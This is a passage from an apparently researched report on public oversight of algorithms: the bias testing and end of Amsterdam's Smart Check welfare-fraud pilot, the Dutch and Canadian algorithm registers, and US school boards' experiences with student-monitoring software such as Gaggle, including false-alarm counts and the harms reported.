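The bias test also did not consider whether applicants had children, a city spokesperson confirmed. The journalists found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children. They also found that the gap grew after reweighting, so correcting the model for nationality had apparently made it less fair to parents.

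Amsterdam had reason to include parenthood in the bias test, because it was one of the risk factors in the Fraud Scorecard, an older system the city had used and abandoned. A reviewer with no knowledge of statistics could have noticed the omission by asking for a list of the groups tested.

Finding the bias required the applicants' records, which privacy law prevented the city from handing over. Lighthouse Reports had asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city immediately disclosed a great deal, including the code and the model. In Rotterdam, the journalists had needed about a year of negotiation to get the model, and they got the records only by accident. For Amsterdam, they agreed to write the tests and send the test code to the city, where officials ran it on the real records and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement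 as the first of its kind, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows.

Those totals were counts of people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly left alone. The city supplied them for eight characteristics (sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood), for the training, test and pilot data, and for the model before and after reweighting. The counts contain no individual records, but anyone can use them to calculate every measure in the city's debate about fairness.

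The arrangement depends on trusting the agency under examination, which could have returned wrong or invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and its results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test records. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they led to the same conclusions. An audit office using the same arrangement would not need to trust the agency as much, since it could send someone to watch the code run and check a few records against the files.

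Totals for one characteristic at a time can also hide bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had raised this in a letter before the pilot. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly overall might still treat migrant women unfairly, and one that treats migrant women fairly might not do so in every postcode. The journalists could have asked for counts of each combination, but the numbers quickly become too small. If the 1,600 applicants divided evenly by sex and nationality, each of the four groups would have 400 people, and even a 7% flag rate would mean only 28 flags per group.

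### Ending the project

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot.

The councillors then examined the project more closely than they had before it started. A committee received the final evaluation in February 2024, and two parties asked for a technical session, held in March. On 17 April the council agreed with the alderman's decision. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot began, which must be a misprint. *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, nearly a year after the journalists began reporting, but they began in early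 2023, so this is probably a slip for autumn 2023.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. There was a case for this, because at the pilot's pace another year would have brought roughly 4,000 to 6,000 more applications, enough to cut the margin of error by about half. The city could also have raised the threshold. And it could have had investigators check the flags without consequences for applicants, as it did before the pilot, so no applicant would have borne the risk of another failure.

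The Participation Council and de Zwart objected to scoring applicants at all, so more data would not have answered them. Groot Wassink also had a political reason to stop. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled talking with a colleague about whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

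Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice in favour of the caseworkers, whose work the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The decision could still be right, since the model had done no better than the caseworkers in the pilot and was biased in the same direction, but it ended the only part of the process in which anyone regularly counted wrongful flags. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the bias in the old system either, and said the council had always maintained that it discriminated.

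The city council had abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the councillors voted, because an evaluation found that it was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members. The mayor and aldermen must give it adequate information in time and explicitly weigh its advice. Van der Vliet and other former members of the Participation Council cannot join because of a rule meant to bring in new people.

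The city has few other ways to detect bias among its caseworkers. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink reported 301 complaints in three years about how the welfare department had treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description. This low number doesn't show that caseworkers are fair, because applicants can't see how caseworkers treat other people.

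The letter also announced a pilot in the city's enforcement work, in which staff would check some people at random as well as those under suspicion. That would give the city the same kind of comparison that Rotterdam had collected until 2021, but for decisions made by people. Amsterdam had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

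## Public registers of algorithms in the Netherlands and Canada

Amsterdam also described Smart Check to the public in the Algorithm Register, a national website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The entry was still there in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the city dropped the model. For a councillor or journalist who has just heard of a system, an entry like this may be the only explanation available without asking the agency.

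### What an entry contains and who writes it

The Dutch government launched the first version of its Algorithm Register in December 2022. The register's introduction lists seven goals, including more trust in government, a clearer view of where government uses algorithms, and more scrutiny by citizens and organisations. These goals can conflict. For example, an entry that reported a failed pilot would help citizens check the government but might not increase their trust in it.

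An entry starts with a status (such as "In use" or "Out of use"), a category, and the names of any impact assessments. It then lists dates, a contact address, and free text on the algorithm's purpose, its advantages, the role of people in decisions, how risks are handled, the data, and the technical design.

The body that uses an algorithm supplies the text of its register entry. In the justice and asylum ministries, a project group helps organisations to phrase their entries in simple Dutch, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. Centric, a software company, has published a short guide meant to make registration easy for every municipality. A councillor may therefore be reading an account by people who have good reason to present the system favourably. In September 2025, when the register was nearly three years old, the interior ministry told parliament that it had asked the government's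 own audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September and 1,486 in June 2026, but it is still far from complete. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that public bodies had published only 2% of their "impactful" algorithms, those that can seriously affect people. The register has a little more than doubled since then, so if the estimate was right and entries for impactful algorithms grew at the same pace, it would now cover less than 5% of them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, finds that smaller organisations lag behind because they have little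 spare capacity.

Registration is voluntary. In January 2026 the register's introduction still said that a legal obligation was coming, although the ministry had told parliament four months earlier that it did not consider one appropriate for now. The ministry preferred to develop standards that an independent auditor could use to test an organisation, whose leaders would then answer to their elected council for the findings. A council would usefully learn from those findings whether staff had followed the standards, but Smart Check had passed several reviews of that kind before it failed.

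### The entry for Smart Check

In June 2026, the Algorithm Register's machine-translated English entry for Smart Check listed its status as "Out of use" and its end date as September 2023. The city had last changed the entry on 10 September 2025.

Almost everything else reads as if the pilot were still going on. In the entry, the city "is conducting a pilot" from April to July 2023 and will decide afterwards whether the new way of working is better for residents. It lists three advantages, and then repeats them under the technical design:

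- The model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality.
- It judges better than a staff member which applications deserve investigation.
- It leads to fewer unnecessary investigations.

The pilot confirmed none of these claims, according to counts the city later gave journalists. The claims were more defensible when the city wrote them, because its earlier tests had found the model more accurate than caseworkers and nearly unbiased on nationality. The city didn't correct them once it had better evidence.

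The September 2025 change was probably a bulk update. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page shows that the city changed its entry on illegal holiday rentals six minutes after the one on Smart Check, and an entry on crowd monitoring four minutes after that. Somebody may have marked the city's old algorithms as out of use without rereading the text. A reader could wrongly infer from the "last change" date that the city had reviewed its claims about the model in 2025.

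If the pilot had gone well and the city had ended the project to save money, the entry could have looked the same. A council elsewhere considering a similar model would find three advantages listed in the entry but no warning.

The entry is much better on procedure. It lists the kinds of data the model used, such as earlier benefits, assets and housing, and describes which employee checked a flag, who investigated and who made the final decision. It links to the data protection assessment but only names the human rights assessment and the city's ethical guide.

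The Hague's entry for an algorithm that checks whether people qualify for benefits is less detailed. Algorithm Register's *Application for benefits Assistance /Bbz Maintenance* classes the algorithm as impactful and in use, but the field for impact assessments is empty, and the city did not change the entry between July 2024 and August 2026. The city may have assessed the algorithm without recording the assessment. A reader comparing the two entries would probably have more confidence in Amsterdam's model, which failed, than in The Hague's, because the register contains no evidence of whether The Hague's works.

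### What readers could learn about Avola

De Troya and colleagues studied the Dutch welfare tool Avola to test how much people whose job is to oversee government can learn from a register entry. The eight participants included four people from the city that used Avola, two from the municipal ombudsman's staff and two from civil society organisations. After interviewing the city's staff, the researchers drew a map of the system, based mainly on its register entry. In a later workshop, six participants marked on paper copies what was missing or unclear.

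The researchers used these notes in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with a loss to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits. Analysts then map who controls what and who reports to whom, and look for actions or omissions that could lead to the loss.

The entry recorded only that the city had done the human rights and data protection assessments ("FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes"). Participants wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The researchers warned that a bare "yes" may give the public a false sense of security. It does not show whether an assessment was thorough. Avola's human rights assessment contained no error figures, and it is probably not the only thin one. A government-commissioned evaluation found that the depth of such assessments varies greatly, according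 to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament.

The entry also stressed that caseworkers make the final decision. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions they work under, such as whether they are short of time or have to justify to quality control staff any departure from Avola's recommendation.

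The entry described how to complain but not what the city did with the complaints. If staff deal with each complaint separately, they may not notice that many people have the same problem, and then nobody will ask the developer to fix it. An ombudsman employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The ombudsman's staff cared more about how a decision affected a person than about how the system worked.

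These risks are hypothetical, and the group was only eight people in one city. But it included specialists in algorithm governance and digital rights, and its members still came away with more questions than answers. Ordinary residents are unlikely to do better. Rotterdam's audit office had concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

### What Utrecht's council learns

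Utrecht has published all 45 of the algorithms it considers impactful. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter* (2025), a press release from the city's audit office, calls this progressive, since many Dutch municipalities have no register. For the audit, the office and the consultancy PBLQ interviewed city staff and examined five of the 45 algorithms closely.

The auditors found the entries too vague and out of date, particularly on risks. The city also didn't explain how it decided which algorithms were impactful, so outsiders could not tell whether it had left out any that belonged on the list.

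The city wants a person to make every decision, but the auditors came across one algorithm that worked with no human involvement. They don't name it, and five algorithms are too few to estimate how many others break the rule. City policy also requires an ethical assessment before an algorithm goes into use. Staff did not properly track whether anyone made the improvements the assessments recommended, and departments often failed to check whether their measures against risks worked. A register entry could therefore truthfully list an assessment and safeguards even if nobody knew whether the safeguards had any effect.

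Utrecht had set no specific goals for its use of algorithms, so it had no indicators to measure its progress. The council received only general information, and its members told the auditors they wanted something more current and specific. The audit office recommended setting clear indicators and agreeing with the council on what information it should receive. This resembles Lindberg's condition that an overseer needs measurable expectations. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes*, a summary of the full report, also recommends making the ethical assessments less optional and training staff better.

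### Canada's list of results

The Canadian government released its first federal AI register in November 2025. Its entries have a "results" field, which the Smart Check entry lacks. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They counted the answers in fields such as status, users and developer. They also sorted the descriptions by what they revealed about the algorithm, the organisation's procedures and the judgement left to staff. One researcher sorted them first and settled doubtful cases with the other three, so the counts are more reliable than the conclusions about wording.

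Many agencies described the results they hoped for, such as a smaller workload or a shorter backlog. The target for one tool, ProteBee, is "reducing the analysis processing time by at least 50%". An official could check this by timing the analyses, and if the register entry also gave the time actually saved, any member of parliament could judge whether the tool had worked. Listing only expected benefits is reasonable for the 44% of systems still in development, but 39%, or about 160 systems, were already in production.

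Agencies also differed in how they wrote about error. Some presented their tools as pilots whose value they were still testing, and some emphasised accuracy or reliability. Others did not mention possible mistakes, even for tools that classify or summarise, which inevitably make some. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data sources.

About 86% of the systems on the list are for government employees, but these can still affect the public. A border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is only advisory or requires officers to do a check.

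The register also doesn't list Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, although lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, lay readers are unlikely to find it, because they search for the name they have seen in the news.

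Das and colleagues found that the register contained few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which a federal directive introduced in 2019 requires for automated decision systems. In an earlier count that they cite, only 4% of 303 automated tools had published government assessments, though some may have fallen outside the directive. Das and colleagues did not test any of the systems, so their study covers what agencies disclose and not how well the tools work.

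### Why a register is still worth having

The most basic use of a register is to tell people which algorithms exist. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government argued that registration first makes an algorithm's existence known, and then its purpose and the data it uses. Rotterdam once lacked a complete list of its own algorithms, and Lighthouse Reports had to track down welfare algorithms through freedom of information requests. A list with a contact address spares outsiders part of that search.

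In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) used the register and other public documents to examine whether the ten largest Dutch municipalities were complying with privacy law. A municipal ombudsman can go further than a campaign group because the council appoints the ombudsman and the city has to cooperate with investigations. If a register entry names a tool, its supplier and its impact assessments, the ombudsman knows which documents to demand.

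Writing register entries can also teach an organisation about its own algorithms. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because they push organisations to take stock of their algorithms and consider the risks. For example, someone filling in the field about risks may discover that no one has looked into them.

Register entries may soon reach the people affected by the algorithms' use. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament in November 2025 that if a risk-scoring tool prompts a check that leads to a decision, the agency must mention this in the decision, preferably with a link to the register or its own website. A claimant could then compare the entry with their own case. For example, a claimant who learns from the entry that an employee should have reviewed the flag first could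 ask whether anyone did.

### Fields that would show a failure

Few additions would be needed to make an entry useful for catching failures. The invented welfare office, whose system should find errors in 200 of every 1,000 claims it flags, might publish the following:

| Added field | Example | What a lay reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and measured result | Expected 200 errors per 1,000 flags, found 50 last year | The system now does no better than random checks |
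| Last test on real cases | March 2024, version 1 (version 3 now in use) | Nobody has tested the current version |
| Complaints and corrections | 140 complaints, 60 upheld, 45 of these about old addresses | The office is using out-of-date records |
| Reason for ending | The pilot led to more investigations and found few extra errors | Another council should not copy the system without asking questions |

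The register would have to prescribe what to measure, because an office that could choose might report accuracy, which would barely change in the same breakdown. The table also leaves out unequal treatment, so the office would need to publish hit rates and false alarms for different groups.

Neither national register has a full set of such fields. The Dutch register has a field for an end date but none for the reason, and it displays the date of the last edit, not the last test. Canada's "results" field could hold measured results if the government required them. Rotterdam's 2025 framework, as written, goes further by requiring a performance target in the register, but readers would also need the measured result.

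Governments have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, because fraudsters could adapt if they knew which indicators a fraud model uses. Dutch agencies may leave these indicators out of the register, but they must be able to justify doing so. The Dutch central government has promised to register its risk-selection tools by the end of 2026 on those terms. The argument does not apply to results, because knowing that 30% of a city's investigations find something, for example, does not help a fraudster avoid one.

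A better objection, especially for small municipalities, is that counting outcomes takes staff time, and an office that has never done it cannot fill in the field. But the register already prints "Field not filled in" where information is missing. If those words appeared next to "measured result", a councillor would see that the office had not reported whether the system worked, and could ask about it at the next meeting.

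## School boards and student monitoring software

In the United States, elected school boards decide whether to pay for software that scans what students write and search for on school laptops and accounts for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. About 1,500 school districts use one such product, Gaggle, to monitor roughly 6 million students, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Lay board members can judge this software's output more easily than a fraud score, because a flag normally comes with the words that triggered it. Anyone who reads a flagged homework essay can see that it is not a threat, but vendors mostly give boards totals rather than the flagged text.

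### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Gaggle scans what students do on school-issued devices at any hour, and on personal devices when they log in to a school account. The technology director in Lawrence, Kansas, told his board that Gaggle looks for keywords such as "suicide", "bomb" or "gun" in emails and online accounts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district soon will have software that uses AI*. It also checks pictures, videos, attachments and links.

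When the algorithm finds a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to human reviewers. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle calls them "trained safety professionals", while students suing the Lawrence district allege that the company outsources the work to contractors. In Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*, the district's spokeswoman described three levels of flag. "Violations", such as swearing, stay in the system without an alert. "Questionable Content" sends a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators. "Potential Student Situations", such as warning signs of suicide or violence, trigger an immediate phone call, text and email. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student. The school therefore sees only some of the activity the algorithm flags, and none that it does not flag.

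Mollenkamp (2025) reports in *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* that only six of about a dozen student monitoring companies have a human review team. GoGuardian, which covers about 27 million students, sells several tools. Kate Prince, a legal intern who co-wrote an account of them for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes three. Admin shows school administrators students' browsing histories and alerts about "offensive" pages, Teacher shows a live feed of students' screens, and Beacon looks for signs that students may harm themselves or others.

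### Alert totals and lives saved

Gaggle's founder, Jeff Patterson, told CBS News that the software had generated more than 140,000 incident alerts in the 2020–21 school year. According to EFF, the company also claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, by measures it designed itself.

The number of alerts rises when more students are in danger, but also when the software mistakes more essays for threats. A count of lives saved is no better, because nobody knows which students would have died without an alert. Companies base these counts on internal data about their own alerts, so the counts would also grow if reviewers marked more alerts as serious.

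In 2024 Budington asked the Lawrence, Kansas, school district for any audits of the effectiveness or bias of Gaggle, its student monitoring software (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). The district had none and could offer as validation only a summary of how many alerts it had received in each category. The company declined to answer in full, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to an EdWeek survey that included 209 of its customers. Of the Gaggle users, 95% said it helped keep students safe. Users of such platforms reported that the software had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years.

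A board member could check that last figure with a single division. Vancouver, Washington, has about 22,000 students, so the survey's rate would mean 110 prevented suicides in two years, about one a week. The district's counsellors could judge whether that is plausible. The same rate across the 6 million students Gaggle monitors would mean 30,000 prevented suicides in two years, while the company claims 5,790 in about five years. A median does not scale up exactly, since large districts may have reported fewer, but the gap is wide enough for a board to ask about it.

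### Vancouver: the flagged documents

Vancouver's contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three school years, about the price of one extra counsellor. When reporters asked for records on the kind of content it flagged, the district accidentally sent links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents with no password protection. This seriously breached the students' privacy, but it also let outsiders read what had set off the alerts.

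Gaggle had marked over 1,000 of the students' documents as possible signs of suicide and almost 800 as possible threats of violence. Many were serious, but many others were false alarms, such as an essay on the importance of consent. At least six students had potentially been outed to school staff after writing about being gay or transgender. After the reporters' discovery, Gaggle began requiring a login to open screenshots more than 72 hours old. Newer screenshots still open without a login so that staff can read them on their phones at night.

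Between October 2023 and October 2024, the software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. Arts students may be in more distress, or they may write more fiction. One arts student, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

School officials told the reporters that even false alarms were worthwhile. A counsellor said that an alert gave her the chance to meet a student she might not have met before. That may well be true, but a board that accepts this reasoning has no way to discover that the software is failing, because it treats serious alerts as proof that the software works and mistaken ones as the start of a useful conversation.

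### Durham: what persuaded a board to stop

Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted Gaggle at six schools in 2021–22. The software flagged 399 items, of which 27 were "possible student situations", according to INDY Week. Most staff surveyed found it helpful, and on 23 January 2023 the district extended it to every school.

Gaggle then flagged 6,578 pieces of content in seven days. The two counts probably measure different things, since the pilot's total covers only the two higher levels and the later total may include swearing. Families heard about the software from a recorded phone call three days after monitoring started.

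On 9 February, Anne Sutkowi-Hemstreet, who runs a local initiative for LGBTQ+ families, told the board that Gaggle had flagged a student at risk of self-harm during the pilot. She said a school counsellor shared the whole report with the parents, who did not support the child's identity and then declined the district's offer of mental health services. The flag may have been correct, but the explanation of it outed the student because it contained more than the parents needed to know to get their child help.

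Board member Natalie Beyer read out a letter from a teacher who had seen students' personal emails, creative writing and photographs in the first week. The teacher's training had not covered how to respond. Two staff members then announced that an alert about a suicide letter had arrived during the meeting. They could not reach the parents, so they had sent the police to the student's home, where the student was safe. At another point Glenn Thompson, then in his final year, told the board about a teacher who had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. Gaggle alerted school officials to what a classmate had disclosed. Neither the class nor the teacher had known about the pilot.

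Durham stopped using Gaggle in May 2023, weeks before its agreement was due to expire, according to Gessner's *North Carolina public schools debate AI and technological approach to safety*. Millicent Rogers, a board member present for the vote, said the reasons were that an outside company was reading students' writing and that its alerts could send police to families' homes. Bryan and Lurye report that the district decided the software was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults.

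None of these reasons concerns how often the software was wrong. Some members needed little persuading. Beyer, for example, had already compared the monitoring to "peeking in their diaries". Others, including the chair, Bettina Umstead, had wanted to learn whether the district was meeting students' needs or causing harm. The accounts of what happened after an alert partly answered that question, which the pilot's totals could not have done. Other boards can learn little from the vote about how well Gaggle finds students in danger. Durham's members judged which harms they would accept, a judgment that requires no technical training.

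### Lawrence: alerts, false alarms and hours

The Lawrence board approved its $162,000 purchase of Gaggle in August 2023 on the consent agenda, a list of items passed in one vote without discussion. Before Gaggle went live in the district, G.R. Gordon-Ross, a board member and software developer, told the local newspaper that it seemed to give "fewer false hits" than the district's existing filter.

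In the four weeks after its launch on 20 November, the software made 408 detections, which led to 188 alerts, nine of them urgent. Mental health staff who had received no training began getting alerts at night and at weekends, and the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised. Gordon-Ross said the purchase should never have been on the consent agenda.

The district pointed out that its old keyword filter had produced 546,572 detections in the same weeks. Nobody had reviewed those detections, whereas human reviewers had already screened Gaggle's 188 alerts. The comparison shows that Gaggle made less work for staff, but it doesn't show that Gaggle was better at finding students in danger. On 1 December an alert led to a brief lockdown at a high school. Officials concluded that nobody had made a threat, and the district announced that the system had "worked as intended".

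Lawrence did at least have data on which alerts proved to be nothing. The Associated Press obtained it through a records request, and Fortune (2025) published the analysis. Combined with what officials have said, it gives a rough account of ten months:

| Lawrence school district, ten months | Figure |
|---|---|
| Alerts | More than 1,200 |
| False alarms (alerts that staff judged to be non-issues) | Almost two thirds, or about 800 |
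| False alarms caused by homework | More than 200 |
| Alerts that staff thought worth attention | More than a third, or about 400 |
| Imminent threats of suicide or violence | "Dozens", according to school officials, who gave no period |
| Staff hours | No official figure; about 600 if each alert took half an hour |

The hit rate of about one in three is better than the invented welfare office's one in five, but it counts every alert that staff didn't dismiss as a hit. Gaggle classed about 5% of the first 188 alerts as urgent. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,200 would be urgent, which fits the officials' "dozens". If each alert took half an hour, staff spent about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, on alerts that turned out to be nothing. A board could weigh those weeks against about 60 urgent cases, or against the time of another counsellor.

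The board did not have such a table when it renewed the contract in July 2024, because the analysis appeared more than a year later. The renewal was again on the consent agenda until Carole Cadue-Blackwood, a board member who works in mental health, asked for a separate vote, according to The Budget (2024), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School. Lewis said that the software had saved lives. The board voted six to one to renew it for the year at $53,411.25, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). Cadue-Blackwood voted against the renewal because the software had been flagging students' art.

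Gaggle labelled pictures by a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts, and the principal called the class in. Even the administrators could not see the pictures, so they could not check the label. Some students compared their backups with what remained in their accounts and showed that the deleted pictures contained no nudity. The district later adjusted the settings.

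Student journalists also tested the software. Their findings shocked board members, the editors said in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*, and administrators told the students to stop testing. Unlike the board, the students knew what they had written, so they could recognise a mistake at once. A board could ask a few volunteers to type agreed phrases every term and record which ones produced an alert.

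### Missed cases and students who stop writing

Alert counts leave out students who were in danger but whom the software did not flag. A district can look for such students by starting with those whom counsellors know to be at risk because a friend, parent or doctor told them. Staff could check how many of these students had written something worrying on a school account, and how many of that group the software had flagged. The numbers would be small, but repeated misses would be hard to dismiss.

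Students who change their behaviour because of monitoring are harder to count. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma had monitored students with Gaggle since 2016, but Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers there, learned of it only when he asked whether his daughter Zoe could bring her own laptop and the district refused. Zoe then stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A counsellor in Vancouver who considers Gaggle good at catching self-harm said that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. Students with no other computer cannot easily do this, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, has warned that students from low-income families therefore get less privacy.

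This makes a fall in alerts hard to interpret. Lawrence received about 47 alerts a week in its first month and an average of about 28 a week over the ten months that the Associated Press analysed. Better settings, school holidays or students moving their conversations to their phones could explain the difference. An anonymous survey asking students what they no longer write or look up would help a board tell these explanations apart.

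In the 2023–24 school year, the Owasso school district received nearly 1,000 alerts from its monitoring software, including 168 for harassment and 281 for suicide. That year Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at its high school, died by suicide after relentless bullying by classmates. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. It is unclear whether any alert concerned Benedict. But the district knew about bullying from families as well as from the software, and more alerts could not make up for its failure to act. District officials believe the software has saved lives but say they do not track how well it works.

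### An arrest that would count as a success

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account, which the school monitored with software called Gaggle. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. The joke triggered the software, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation, according to the Associated Press story that also appeared on MarketBeat as *Students have been called to the office*.

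The girl's mother blames software that picks out words regardless of context. Patterson blames the school for not treating the message as "a teachable moment". A new state law also required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room for judgement. All three probably contributed. In a table like the one for Lawrence, the case could easily be counted as an imminent threat, because the software found a violent message and the police acted within hours. Someone would have to read the rest of the conversation to reclassify it as a false alarm.

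Figures from Polk County, Florida, have the same weakness. Over four years the district's safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts, and 72 cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health emergencies. Like foster placements in the child welfare models, the 72 cases reflect adults' decisions rather than how much danger the children were in, though a vendor could present them as 72 rescues. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says very many children remember these examinations as traumatic. The district could learn more by asking in how many of the 72 cases the examining doctors judged the child to be at risk.

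### The Red Flag Machine

EFF built an online quiz called the Red Flag Machine to show how GoGuardian flags web pages. It first filed dozens of public records requests and analysed tens of thousands of the software's results from several schools. The quiz shows visitors a website that GoGuardian flagged and asks them to guess which keyword triggered the flag. The flagged pages included college websites, counselling sites, news, and information on sexual health and LGBTQ topics. In The Record's *Probe of school surveillance software finds privacy abuses, inaccurate results*, EFF's director of investigations, Dave Maass, also mentioned flagged biographies of the cast of *Shark Tank*, a television show about investors, and fitness guides for the Marine Corps. Students could still open the pages, but administrators could see that they had.

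The quiz explains the system by example, without numbers or technical terms. Visitors who keep guessing wrong soon learn that the software reacts to words, not to what a page is about. A list of inputs would not have made this overall behavior so plain. Taking part may also help, since the apartment-price experiments suggested that people who first commit to a guess tend to notice a model's mistakes more.

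The quiz is weak evidence, though, because EFF chose the pages. Even if 99% of GoGuardian's flags were correct, tens of thousands of flags would include hundreds of absurd ones, enough for a quiz. EFF bases its claim that false alarms heavily outnumber correct flags on its analysis of the records. It suspects, more tentatively, that Beacon may be little better. A GoGuardian spokesperson told The Record that schools have a responsibility to keep students safe and that the software gives access to legitimate educational tools, but the published reply included no error rate.

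A school board could turn the idea into a proper test by drawing its examples at random. Staff could take 50 of the past year's alerts, remove identifying details, and ask board members to mark each as serious, minor or a mistake. If the members marked 33 as mistakes, the true share among all the year's alerts would probably be between 53% and 79%. That range is wide, but it would still contradict a claim that false alarms are rare. The members would also see the kind of writing that their district was reading, which in Durham mattered more than the figures.

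### The case for the software

Counsellors make the best case for monitoring. The Vancouver counsellor who mentioned workarounds receives three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts the parents immediately in about half of cases. Often the family has no idea anything is wrong. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to staff. The former superintendent, Susan Enfield, called it the student's way of asking for help.

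On this view, a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable, because a mistaken alert leads to an awkward conversation while a missed one may result in a death. The argument is sound where a trained person talks to the student after an alert, but much weaker where a false alarm can lead to the student being jailed or facing hostile parents. A board therefore has to know what its staff do with an alert before deciding how many mistakes to tolerate.

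Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored to a playground without fences, and adds that a school would be liable if a student made a threat on its computers. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems, a competitor, says the software lets understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Both describe how schools ought to use the products.

Independent research has not settled whether monitoring makes students safer. In a 2023 study, RAND, a research organisation, found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and said that nobody had comprehensively examined the effect on suicide prevention. EFF describes the study as showing that the software may do more harm than good, a stronger claim than the finding Bryan and Lurye quote. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, says that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

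Suicide is too rare for one district's figures to show whether the software prevents it. A study would need to compare many districts that adopted the software at different times, and to measure more common outcomes such as hospital visits for self-harm. Evidence on bias is also thin. A US Senate investigation in 2022 found that four leading companies had taken no steps to determine whether their products were biased. In 2023, Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian". That should reduce the number of flags on LGBTQ students, but an alert about self-harm can still out a student because it can include whatever else they wrote.

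### Contracts and records

Vendors don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so a board is most likely to get them before it signs a contract. The contract could require a monthly count of alerts and how staff resolved them, notice of any change to the word list, and permission to send test messages. If the vendor refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, as Idaho did with its budget formula, the board can buy another product or none at all without going to court. New Hanover County Schools in North Carolina recently turned down state money for software that analyses camera feeds. Tim Merrick, a board member who voted against it, cited the software's "great propensity for false positives".

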